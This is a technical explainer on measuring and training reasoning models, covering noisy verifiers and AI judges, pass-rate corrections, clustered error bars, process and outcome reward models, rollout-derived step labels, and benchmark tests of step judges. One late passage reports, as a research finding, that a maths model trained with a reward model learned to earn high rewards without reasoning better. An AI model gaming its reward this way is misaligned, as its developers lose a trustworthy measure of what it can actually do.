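Even a check of the final answer can go wrong because of formatting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem with the answer 448/15625, where a rule-based checker rejected a model's equivalent answer, 0.028672, because it was not written as a fraction. Over 500 problems, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly passed none, which made the pass rate 10.4 points too low. An AI judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly passed 168, which made the pass rate 17.4 points too high.

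Errors are harder to correct when they depend on the problem or the answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a checker that allowed a fixed percentage of error. It accepted off-by-one answers whenever the number was at least 10,000 and rejected them for smaller numbers. Its average error rate would therefore be misleading for a test with mostly large answers.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose 60% of a system's solutions are sound, and the judge passes 95% of sound solutions and 20% of unsound ones. The observed pass rate is

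0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It subtracts the pass rate for unsound work from the observed pass rate, and divides the result by the difference between the pass rates for sound and unsound work:

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60.

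The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to soundness. With J = 0.75, a true difference of 10 points between two systems appears as 7.5 points. This judge overstates the share of sound solutions when the true share is below 80% and understates it above 80%.

The correction requires knowing how often the judge passes sound work and how often the judge passes unsound work. An observed pass rate of 65% could also come from a perfect judge if 65% of the solutions are sound, or from a judge who passes 95% of sound work and 35% of unsound work if 50% of the solutions are sound.

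Human verdicts may also need correcting. Pairs of judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of proofs, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Suppose the judges found flaws in 8% of Gemini's proofs with correct answers. If they failed 5% of good proofs and passed 5% of bad ones, the true share of flawed proofs would be (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 3.3%. But most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error. If judges made only that kind of mistake, the true share would be above 8%.

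### When the error rates are estimates

Analysts usually estimate a judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of solutions that people have also labelled. Suppose an AI judge gives verdicts on 1,000 new solutions, and people label another 200, of which 120 are sound and 80 are unsound. The variance formula used by Lee and colleagues adds the uncertainty from the observed pass rate and from the judge's pass rates for unsound and sound work:

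(0.65 × 0.35/1000 + 0.4² × 0.20 × 0.80/80 + 0.6² × 0.95 × 0.05/120) / 0.75² ≈ 0.0012.

The standard error is the square root, about 3.5 points. It would be 2.0 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. With only 48 labelled solutions in the same proportions, it would be 6.2 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) likewise concludes that 48 calibration examples for each condition are too few for a precise corrected result.

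The 200 human labels alone would also give a standard error of 3.5 points, so with this formula the 1,000 AI verdicts add almost no precision. Even unlimited AI verdicts would reduce the error only to 2.9 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to make corrected verdicts more precise than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

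*Prediction-powered inference* combines the two sources more efficiently. It starts with the share of calibration solutions that people judged sound, then adds a multiple of the AI judge's pass rate on the new solutions minus its pass rate on the calibration solutions. With the best multiple, about 0.66 here, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

However, this method assumes that the calibration solutions are as good on average as the new ones. If only half of the calibration solutions were sound, it would give about 55% instead of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 60%, as long as the judge's error rates were the same in both sets.

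Those error rates can also differ between the systems under comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows:

| Method | Estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
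| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration sets | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models gave a worse estimate than the raw verdicts did. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Only separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave an interval that contained the true lead, but it was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems.

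### Many samples on few problems

These standard errors assume independent verdicts, but repeated attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, so their verdicts are correlated. Suppose a system attempts 50 problems 20 times each and succeeds half the time overall. If all 1,000 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/1000), or 1.6 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the labels for each problem and calculating the standard error from those averages. In one of his examples, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is then 1/12, and the average variance of repeated labels on the same problem is 1/6. With 20 attempts at each of 50 problems, the *clustered standard error* is

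√((1/12 + (1/6)/20) / 50) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. Two labels for the same problem have a correlation of 1/3, which increases the variance by a factor of 1 + 19/3, or about 7.3. The 1,000 labels are therefore worth about 136 independent ones.

| Problems | Attempts at each | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |

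More attempts at the same problems soon stop improving an estimate of the system's general success rate, because they don't show how it would do on other problems. If the goal is to estimate the success rate on these 50 problems alone, differences in their difficulty don't add uncertainty, and 20 attempts at each give a standard error of 1.3 points.

Related questions cause the same problem even without repeated attempts. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on clustered standard errors can be unreliable with few questions, and suggests a Bayesian model instead.

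Testing two systems on the same problems makes their comparison less uncertain. If each system attempts the same 50 problems 20 times and their success rates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points. With separate sets of 50 problems, it would be 6.1 points.

### What an outcome reward model learns

An outcome reward model predicts the outcome label from the text of a solution, so a developer can use it when the correct answer is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the original method, in which developers copy the final label to every token (a word or part of a word) of the solution, then train the model to predict the label at each token from the text up to that point.

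Suppose 20 training solutions to the algebra problem start with the same two steps, and 14 of them reach the correct answer. After the second step, the model has the same text to work from in all 20 cases, but the label is 1 in 14 of them and 0 in the other six. If it predicts a probability v, its training loss at that point is

−14 log v − 6 log(1 − v),

which is smallest at v = 0.7. The best prediction is therefore the step value, the chance that this solver will reach the correct answer from here. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) proves the same result for squared error. (Developers can also estimate step value directly by having the solver finish the solution many times from the same point.)

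A step's value can differ from its validity. Suppose Solver 2 often makes the sign error in B and usually makes a second error that cancels it, and so reaches 14 in 90% of attempts after the first error. The best prediction then rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after an invalid step. A valid step that leads to difficult algebra might have a value of only 0.3. At the end of the solution, the model should give B a probability close to 1, because B's label is 1.

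Errors in the labels also affect what the model learns. If the judge passes 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones at random, the best prediction for a step with value v is 0.20 + 0.75v. Values of 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.725 and 0.875, in the same order. If the judge is more likely to pass wrong results when solutions are long, the order can change, and the model may learn to prefer longer solutions.

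In practice, most partial solutions appear only once in the training data, so the model has to estimate their values from similar text. The estimates also depend on where in the text the model is trained to give scores. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, studied reward models trained on comparisons, which usually learn to score only the last token. Their scores partway through two answers identified the better one 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Training the earlier scores to predict the final reward raised this to 88.9%.

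## Labels on each step of the work

A process label can record three different things. *Step validity* is whether a step is correct given what came before it. The *position of the first error* is the number of the earliest invalid step, if there is one. *Step value*, which an outcome reward model learns to predict, is a given solver's chance of reaching a correct result from that step. The three often agree, but a short trace is enough to separate them. In this attempt at the algebra problem, the solver takes an awkward route, makes a slip and then notices it. (The values are invented.)

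| Step | Valid? | No error so far? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | yes | yes | 0.70 |
| 2. Square both sides and clear the fractions: 25x² = 4(3x − 7)² | yes | yes | 0.20 |
| 3. Expand: 25x² = 36x² − 84x + 196 | no | no | 0.10 |
| 4. Correction: the middle term is −168x, so 11x² − 168x + 196 = 0 | yes | no | 0.60 |
| 5. The solutions are 14 and 14/11, and only 14 fits the original equation | yes | no | 1.00 |

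Step 2 is valid but leads to a quadratic equation that this solver usually gets wrong. Step 3 is invalid, but the solver corrects the error one step later. A stronger solver might succeed 95% of the time after step 2, which would raise the step's value without changing its validity.

Labelling instructions sometimes mix these meanings. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step neutral if it is technically valid but a poor suggestion, and some annotators might describe step 2 that way. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step can count as good if it goes in an unhelpful direction but the approach is logical, or if it corrects an earlier mistake, so steps 2 and 4 could both count as good. But even a correct step counts as bad if it takes a lot of effort to check.

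A step's validity is hardest to define after an error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The next steps may follow the rules of algebra and still be about the wrong number. The step judges that ProcessBench tests therefore have to find only the first error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (a different team from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), instead label *prefixes*, meaning everything up to a given step. A prefix is wrong if it contains any error, so once one prefix is wrong, all the longer ones are too.

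### The first error as a waiting time

The position of the first error is a kind of data that medical statisticians know well, the time until an event. At each step, a solver that has made no mistake so far has some chance h of making its first one. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard*. If it is the same at every step,

P(first error at step t) = (1 − h)^(t − 1) × h and P(no error in T steps) = (1 − h)^T.

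*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution if each step has the same chance of being wrong when all earlier steps are correct. If that chance is 5%, ten steps are free of errors 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

A trace with no error is *right-censored*, which *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) defines as having an observed time no longer than the true time. Ten clean steps show only that the first error would have come after step 10 if the solution had continued. Discarding these traces or counting labels after the first error gives the wrong hazard. The table shows the expected results for 100 ten-step traces with a true hazard of 5%.

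| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First errors, divided by all steps up to and including the first error | 40/802 | 5% |
| The same, without the error-free traces | 40/204 | 20% |
| Every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong | 238/1000 | 24% |

In the part of Lightman and colleagues' data that Ye and colleagues used, annotators stopped at the first error, and 129 of 1,152 steps were errors, a hazard of 11.2%. This is probably higher than the solver's usual rate, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately gave annotators convincing solutions with wrong answers.

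A hazard also depends on what counts as a step. Merging the ten steps into five longer ones raises the hazard from 5% to 9.75%, although the solutions are the same. Zheng and colleagues found that some models split their work into many tiny steps and others into a few long paragraphs, so they had an AI model redraw the step boundaries before anyone labelled the solutions.

The hazard doesn't have to be constant. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the probability that the first error is at step j as

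(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_(j−1)) × h_j,

where each step has its own hazard. An error-free trace contributes only the factors of the form 1 − h, which is how the formula handles censoring. No label after the first error appears anywhere in it.

In real solutions, the hazard does seem to vary from step to step. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) analysed solutions from 14 models and found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. If the hazard were constant, first errors would be most common at step 1, because every solution reaches step 1 and fewer reach each later step without an error. Zheng and colleagues' finding that many errors come early is weaker evidence, since a constant hazard would also produce it.

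To estimate how the hazard changes, an analyst can fit a logistic regression with one row of data for each step up to and including the first error. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method for a different event, an AI agent's decision to end an episode of up to 20 steps:

log(h/(1 − h)) = effect of the step number + effects of the model and conditions.

The model and conditions matter here because a mixture of problems can look like a changing hazard. Suppose the hazard is always 1% on half of the problems and always 9% on the other half. The average is 5% at step 1. By step 10, many traces on the hard problems have already gone wrong, so the average among traces still free of errors is 3.6%, even though the hazard on each problem hasn't changed. The mixture also leaves 65% of ten-step traces free of errors, compared with 60% if the hazard were 5% on every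 problem.

### Why steps are not independent observations

A dataset of 100 ten-step traces has 1,000 labels, but they aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Jia and colleagues give three reasons: a solver writes each step in response to the earlier ones, each prefix contains all the shorter prefixes, and prefix labels can change from right to wrong but never back.

If the 1,000 labels behind the 24% in the table above were independent, its standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. It is actually 3.4 points, because an early error makes nearly a whole trace wrong. The 1,000 labels therefore give about as much information as 155 independent ones. Estimating the hazard from the steps up to the first error avoids this, but traces on the same problem are still dependent because they share its difficulty, just as repeated outcome labels do.

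Dependence also affects what a model learns. A *process reward model* is trained to predict step labels, usually with a separate prediction after each step. Jia and colleagues tried to train one from outcome labels alone. The model predicted an error probability for each prefix (the solution up to a given step), and they used the highest of these as the prediction for the whole solution. The model soon gave meaningful predictions only for the complete solution and a trivial value for every shorter prefix. A weighted average that gave higher probabilities more weight worked better. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, one such weighting gives 0.87, compared with a plain average of 0.37.

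### Errors that the solver repairs

The first-error model is a poor description of the five-step trace, in which the solver fixes its mistake and ends with sound work. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give each step two probabilities. The *break* probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into work that was sound, and the *repair* probability β is the chance that it fixes work that contained one. If p is the probability that the work so far has no unresolved error, then

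new p = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β.

Suppose p is 0.90 after step 2. If step 3 has α = 0.8 and β = 0, p drops to 0.18. If step 4 has α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, p rises to 0.91. If β were always 0, p could never rise, and the formula would reduce to the first-error model.

This gives the word "valid" another meaning. In answer C from the first section, the last step correctly solves the wrong equation. That step is valid given what came before, but the state of the work is still bad because the error hasn't been fixed.

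Gan and colleagues trained their model on a fifth of the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, together with outcome labels that supervise only the final state. Averaged over several tests, it beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an earlier process reward model, by 5.6% in beam search (which extends only the most promising partial solutions) and by 2.1% as a reward for reinforcement learning. But most of the human labels stop at the first error, so they contain few examples of repairs. The model must learn about repairs mainly from whether the final answers were right, and a solution can reach a right answer without repairing its errors.

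### From step scores to one verdict

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Four common rules for doing this can lead to different choices. Here each score is the probability that a step is correct if all the earlier ones are.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 100 steps at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
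| Q: 5 steps at 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| R: 10 steps at 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Solution P scores very well under three of the rules but has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. Solution Q has the best chance of being entirely correct, even though one of its steps is no more than 50% likely to be right.

**Product.** Lightman and colleagues treat the product of the scores as the probability that every step is correct. The product is exactly that probability if each score has the meaning given above, even when errors in different steps are related. But it is sensitive to small errors in the scores. If a process reward model gave each step of P a score of 0.97, the product would be 0.05.

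Multiplying prefix scores gives the wrong probability that all the steps are correct, because each score already covers the earlier steps. If the prefix scores for three steps are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, the probability that all three steps are correct is 0.86, but the product of the scores is 0.74.

The **minimum** rule gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. If each score is a step's overall chance of being correct, the minimum is the highest possible probability that all the steps are correct. The true probability is that high only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is. With 100 steps at 99%, it could be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the errors are related.

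The last step's score is the right summary of a solution when scores measure step value, because the value at the end is the chance that the finished solution has the correct answer. It also works for prefix scores. When each step is judged on its own, the last score reflects only the final step.

**Mean.** Averaging lets good steps make up for bad ones. One fatal error in a 100-step solution lowers the mean by at most 0.01. *PRISM* (2026) averages steps this way, counting neutral ones as half correct, but adds a verdict on the final answer. A solution scores below 0.3 if the judge marks its final answer wrong and at least 0.5 if the judge marks it right, however many of its steps are correct.

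The best rule therefore depends on what the labels mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared three of the rules on models trained on different labels. Using the last score worked best for models trained on estimates of step value, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on human or AI judgments of whether each step was valid.

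### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often label a step with an estimate of its value. They have a solver finish the solution several times from that step and check the final answers. Each continuation is a *rollout*. The *soft label* is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the *hard label* is 1 if any rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

With K rollouts from a step of value v, the hard label is 0 with probability (1 − v)^K. A valid step with a value of 0.2 and a wrong step with a value of 0.1, like steps 2 and 3 in the trace, then get these labels:

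| Rule | Valid step marked wrong | Wrong step marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rollouts, at least 1 success | 17% | 57% |
| 8 rollouts, at least 2 successes | 50% | 19% |
| 32 rollouts, at least 1 success | 0.1% | 97% |

Quadrupling the rollouts almost eliminates the risk that a hard label marks a correct step as wrong, but makes it nearly certain to mark a wrong step as correct if the solver can sometimes recover from it. With enough rollouts, the hard label measures only whether the solver can ever reach the answer from that step. The soft label becomes more precise with more rollouts, but it converges on the solver's probability of reaching the answer, so it can't reveal an error from which the solver nearly always recovers.

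The number of successes is useful information that the hard label discards. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same binomial model to show that steps marked right after only a few successful rollouts have the noisiest labels. Suppose 80% of steps are valid with a value of 0.5 and the rest are wrong with a value of 0.1. Of the steps with exactly one success in eight rollouts, 75% are wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the steps with four successes.

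Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven solvers with human labels. The hard labels were right for 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the solver. Larger solvers didn't reliably produce more accurate labels. A 32-billion-parameter model's labels were 63.1% accurate, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 65.5%. One reason may be that strong solvers are better at recovering from errors, which makes wrong steps look right.

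*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in where rollouts placed errors. Four models produced eight rollouts per step on the solutions in ProcessBench, where experts had already located the first error. Rollouts placed the error too early mostly on problems that the model producing them seldom solved. For the more capable of the two models analysed most closely, rollouts placed the error too late mostly on problems that it usually solved, as one would expect if it kept correcting the error in later steps.

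### Cleaning up rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues tested three sources of labels by training process reward models on each and measuring how well each model located first errors in ProcessBench, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
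| AI judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. The human labels come from other problems and solutions, so their lead could be partly due to the different data.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the AI judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A model trained on these located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the AI judge's labels. Agreement works as a filter because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. An AI judge may misread a step, but unlike rollouts, it doesn't mark a step as wrong just because the solver is weak. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it probably discards many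 of the hardest cases.

In a larger experiment, the filter cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. This makes sense if the goal is to judge validity, since a soft label gives a correct step like step 2 a score of only 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful rollout to label a step correct, and performance got worse as the requirement rose. On the unfiltered data, marking valid steps as wrong seems to have hurt performance more than marking wrong steps as right.

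Other methods correct individual labels instead of discarding samples. Xie and colleagues have an AI model read each successful rollout, and they count the rollout as a failure if it reached the answer by revising the step in question. For one 7-billion-parameter solver, this raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%, or to 71.0% when a larger model did the checking.

They then train a process reward model, replace any label that differs too much from the model's prediction, and train again. The model's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original rollout labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. This method assumes that strong disagreement usually means a bad label. If the model has learned a mistake, retraining could reinforce it.

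Ding and colleagues correct for the solver's ability without a second model. They divide a step's soft label by the share of attempts in which the solver gets the whole problem right, and cap the result at 1. If the solver gets a problem right 25% of the time, a valid step with a soft label of 0.2 rises to 0.8, but a wrong step with a soft label of 0.1 also rises, to 0.4. They use these corrected labels only near the apparent first error, where rollouts are least reliable, and hard labels elsewhere.

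They also reduce the number of rollouts, since a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80. If a solver usually gets a problem right, they treat its solutions with correct answers as error-free without checking the steps, and run rollouts only on those with wrong answers. The whole method used 6% of the computing needed for ordinary rollout labels and raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. The three teams' different starting scores (40.1, 30.4 and 19.9) show how much the data and training set-up matter, so their final scores can't be used to rank their methods.

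Gadetsky and colleagues use no step labels or correct answers. They give a language model a solution with a plus after each step before a proposed first error and a minus after the error, then add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to these marks. A higher total means that position is more plausible under the model. Scoring several solutions together makes the judgments more reliable. However, the total can become very high when the proposed error is at the same position in every solution, regardless of where the real errors are, so the method needs a correction for this.

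They then train a process reward model to choose positions with high totals. It scored 58.3 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems and 39.8 on its hardest ones, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 when the same language model judged each solution separately. The training signal still comes entirely from the language model's own judgments of the steps, so the method can't correct an error that the model consistently accepts.

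### Two tests of a step judge

Accuracy on individual steps is a misleading test of a judge because most steps are correct. The AI judge that Ye and colleagues studied labeled 78.6% of steps accurately, but a judge that marked every step as correct would have had an accuracy of 88.8%.

ProcessBench avoids this problem. It has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level, and a judge has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for solutions with and without errors, then take the harmonic mean, known as F1. A judge with accuracies of 90% and 10% gets an F1 of 18, and one that never finds an error gets 0. A judge gets no credit for naming the step next to the right one, so it can score badly even if it is usually close.

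The experts who labelled these solutions often disagreed. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. On the hardest set of problems, the first three agreed on only 47.8% of the solutions with errors. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts gave the same answer. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases where the first error is debatable, and judges may do worse on solutions that haven't been filtered this way.

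The other common test is best-of-N sampling, which counts how often the solution that the judge scores highest has the correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight solutions per problem on the models from their comparison of label sources:

| Judge | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rollouts, new data | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Trained on an AI judge's labels | 65.3% | 46.5 |
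| Trained on human labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Outcome reward model, 72 billion parameters | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Final process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 69.3% | 78.3 |

The first three judges rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The last two are almost equally good at choosing solutions, but one is about twice as good as the other at finding errors.

The tests can disagree because they reward different things. Suppose a judge must choose between answer B, which reaches the correct result, 14, through two errors that cancel, and a solution that is sound until a subtle slip at the end gives 15. A judge that detects B's errors but misses the slip picks the wrong answer and loses a point in the best-of-N test. A judge that checks only the final number could choose B and gain a point. ProcessBench, however, gives credit for finding B's first error.

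Cases like B are common on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest Olympiad-level problems. Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models on these flawed solutions. Apart from their own two final models, none located the error in more than 40% of cases on average.

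Some process reward models seem to have shifted from scoring each step to scoring the final answer. In four of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, the lowest score has the most influence, so these models' choices depended heavily on the step that contains the answer.

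The reversal among the first three judges is less certain than the gap in the last two rows. Those three judges' best-of-8 accuracies span one percentage point, and all three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The model trained on the older Math-Shepherd rollouts was the worst of the four on both tests, so rollout labels don't always help with choosing answers. But Zhang and colleagues scored every model in this comparison with the product rule, which suits human labels better than rollout labels. Using the last score instead might have widened the lead of the other model trained on rollouts.

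Best-of-8 results can also be too close to distinguish judges. Gadetsky and colleagues compared their label-free model with nine process reward models trained on human labels or on labels derived from final answers. All ten had an average accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect choice would have given 69.1%. They conclude that a judge can be useful without locating errors precisely, but results this close together can't show that locating errors doesn't matter.

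A larger difference appeared when the label-free judge and one of the same design, trained on human step labels, served as rewards for reinforcement learning. With the human-label judge as the only reward, the training of one 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed within 50 rounds, because the maths model had learned to earn high rewards without reasoning better. The label-free reward showed no such problem with that model, although both rewards eventually failed with a general-purpose model of the same size. Best-of-8 had not revealed the difference between the judges, with accuracies of 60.1% for the label-free judge and 60.0% for the other.

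## Recovering the quality of steps from final results

Final results are easier to check than steps, so developers would like to infer the quality of each step from the results alone. Whether they can depends on which steps occur together.

Suppose a grader gives each solution a total score without showing how many points each step earned. A solution may include a diagram, a check of the answer, both or neither, and it also earns points for the rest of the work. Here are two sets of four traces:

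| Trace | Set 1 contains | Total | Set 2 contains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | 2 | neither | 2 |
| 2 | neither | 2 | diagram | 5 |
| 3 | both | 7 | check | 4 |
| 4 | both | 7 | both | 7 |

In set 1, the diagram and the check are together worth 5 points. They could be worth 3 and 2, or 5 and 0, and more traces of the same kind would not show which. In set 2, traces 1 and 2 differ only in the diagram, so it is worth 3 points. Comparing traces 1 and 3 shows that the check is worth 2. Trace 4 confirms that the points add up, because 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

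When the totals are noisy, an analyst can use regression to find the step values that fit them best. If the totals in set 2 were 2.2, 4.8, 4.1 and 6.9, the estimate for the diagram would be

((4.8 + 6.9) − (2.2 + 4.1)) / 2 = 2.7,

and the estimate for the check would be 2.0.

Two steps that nearly always occur together are identifiable, but separating them takes many more traces. If each step appears in half of the traces, and 98% of traces contain both or neither, the analyst needs about 13 times as many traces as if the steps occurred independently.

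### Two early trials

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on grade-school maths problems. According to a summary by Lightman and colleagues, the two approaches produced similar final-answer performance, but process supervision led to fewer right answers with wrong reasoning. Both findings can hold because a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues ran their own comparison in 2023 with a stronger base model, much more human feedback and harder problems. They kept the solver fixed and trained only the reward models, then measured how often the solution with the highest reward had the correct answer. Their large process reward model, trained on 800,000 step labels from 75,000 solutions, picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to choose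 from, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The training data for these two reward models differed in more than the labels. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, while annotators had mostly labelled convincing solutions with wrong answers. A smaller experiment removed these differences by using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and small reward models trained on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

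- step labels from the large model
- pass-or-fail verdicts on whole solutions from the large model
- automatic checks of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every data size. The large model's verdicts also worked noticeably better than the automatic checks.

Lightman and colleagues were unsure which kind of outcome label made the fairer baseline. Automatic checks are closer to the usual meaning of outcome supervision, but they pass solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the test problems may exaggerate this weakness. They preferred the large model's labels but encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions.

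How to interpret the advantage of step labels depends on the baseline. When the large model supplies both the step labels and the verdicts on whole solutions, the advantage comes mainly from knowing where the first error is. For a ten-step solution, a verdict has two possible values, while a label for the first error has eleven (one for each step and one for no error). When the baseline is automatic checks, the advantage also reflects the flawed solutions that the checks pass. However, the large model had learned from human step labels, so a developer who had only final answers could not have obtained its verdicts.

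Later work weakened the case for collecting human step labels. Developers began to derive step labels from rollouts and trained strong reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for final answers. The 2023 trial also couldn't show whether outcome labels did worse because they lacked the necessary information or because the training method failed to extract it.

### When totals are enough

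Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue that any gap probably comes from the training methods. In their model, a solver faces a situation at each step and chooses what to do next. Each combination of situation and choice has a fixed reward, but the data include only the total reward for the trace.

They first choose the reward function that minimizes

Σ (sum of the predicted step rewards − observed total)²,

where the outer sum covers all the traces. This is the same kind of regression as in the diagram example. They then use the fitted function to fill in the missing step rewards on a separate half of the data, and pass the result to any learning method that needs step rewards.

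The regression is accurate for the solver that produced the data, but a developer wants to use it to train a different solver. *Coverage* measures how much this difference matters. For each combination of situation and choice, we divide how often the new solver reaches it by how often the old solver did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new solver makes a choice in 20% of traces and the old solver made it in 2%, C is at least 10.

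Jia and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the error in the new solver's estimated average total is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of traces, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the number of steps doubles and C stays the same, eight times as many traces give the same guarantee. The cost is therefore polynomial in the number of steps, not exponential.

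The theorem is useful because C can be small even when the new solver's traces are very rare in the data. Suppose a solver chooses between two methods at each of 40 steps, and no choice affects the later situations. The old solver picks at random, and the new one always picks method 1. The new solver makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. But it produces its full trace 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) times as often. An analysis based on whole-trace coverage would depend on that number, while the theorem's bound depends on 2 × 40³, or 128,000.

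Errors in the fitted rewards can cancel in the totals, and if they do so throughout the data, they also cancel for the new solver. Suppose there are two ways to reach the midpoint of a solution and two ways to finish from there, and the data contain all four combinations. The fitted rewards could be 0.3 too high for both beginnings and 0.3 too low for both endings without changing any total. But if they were too high for only one beginning, at least one total would be wrong. Errors that leave all four totals correct therefore still cancel when the new solver uses the combinations in different proportions. The proof extends this idea to every situation that the old solver visits often enough.

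So the theorem guarantees an accurate average total for a solver, but not an accurate reward for each step. It also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. To choose the best of many solvers, the developer needs either good coverage of all of them or a more cautious method that requires coverage only of the best one. Preferences between whole traces can replace totals if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the error bound then grows exponentially with the range of the totals.

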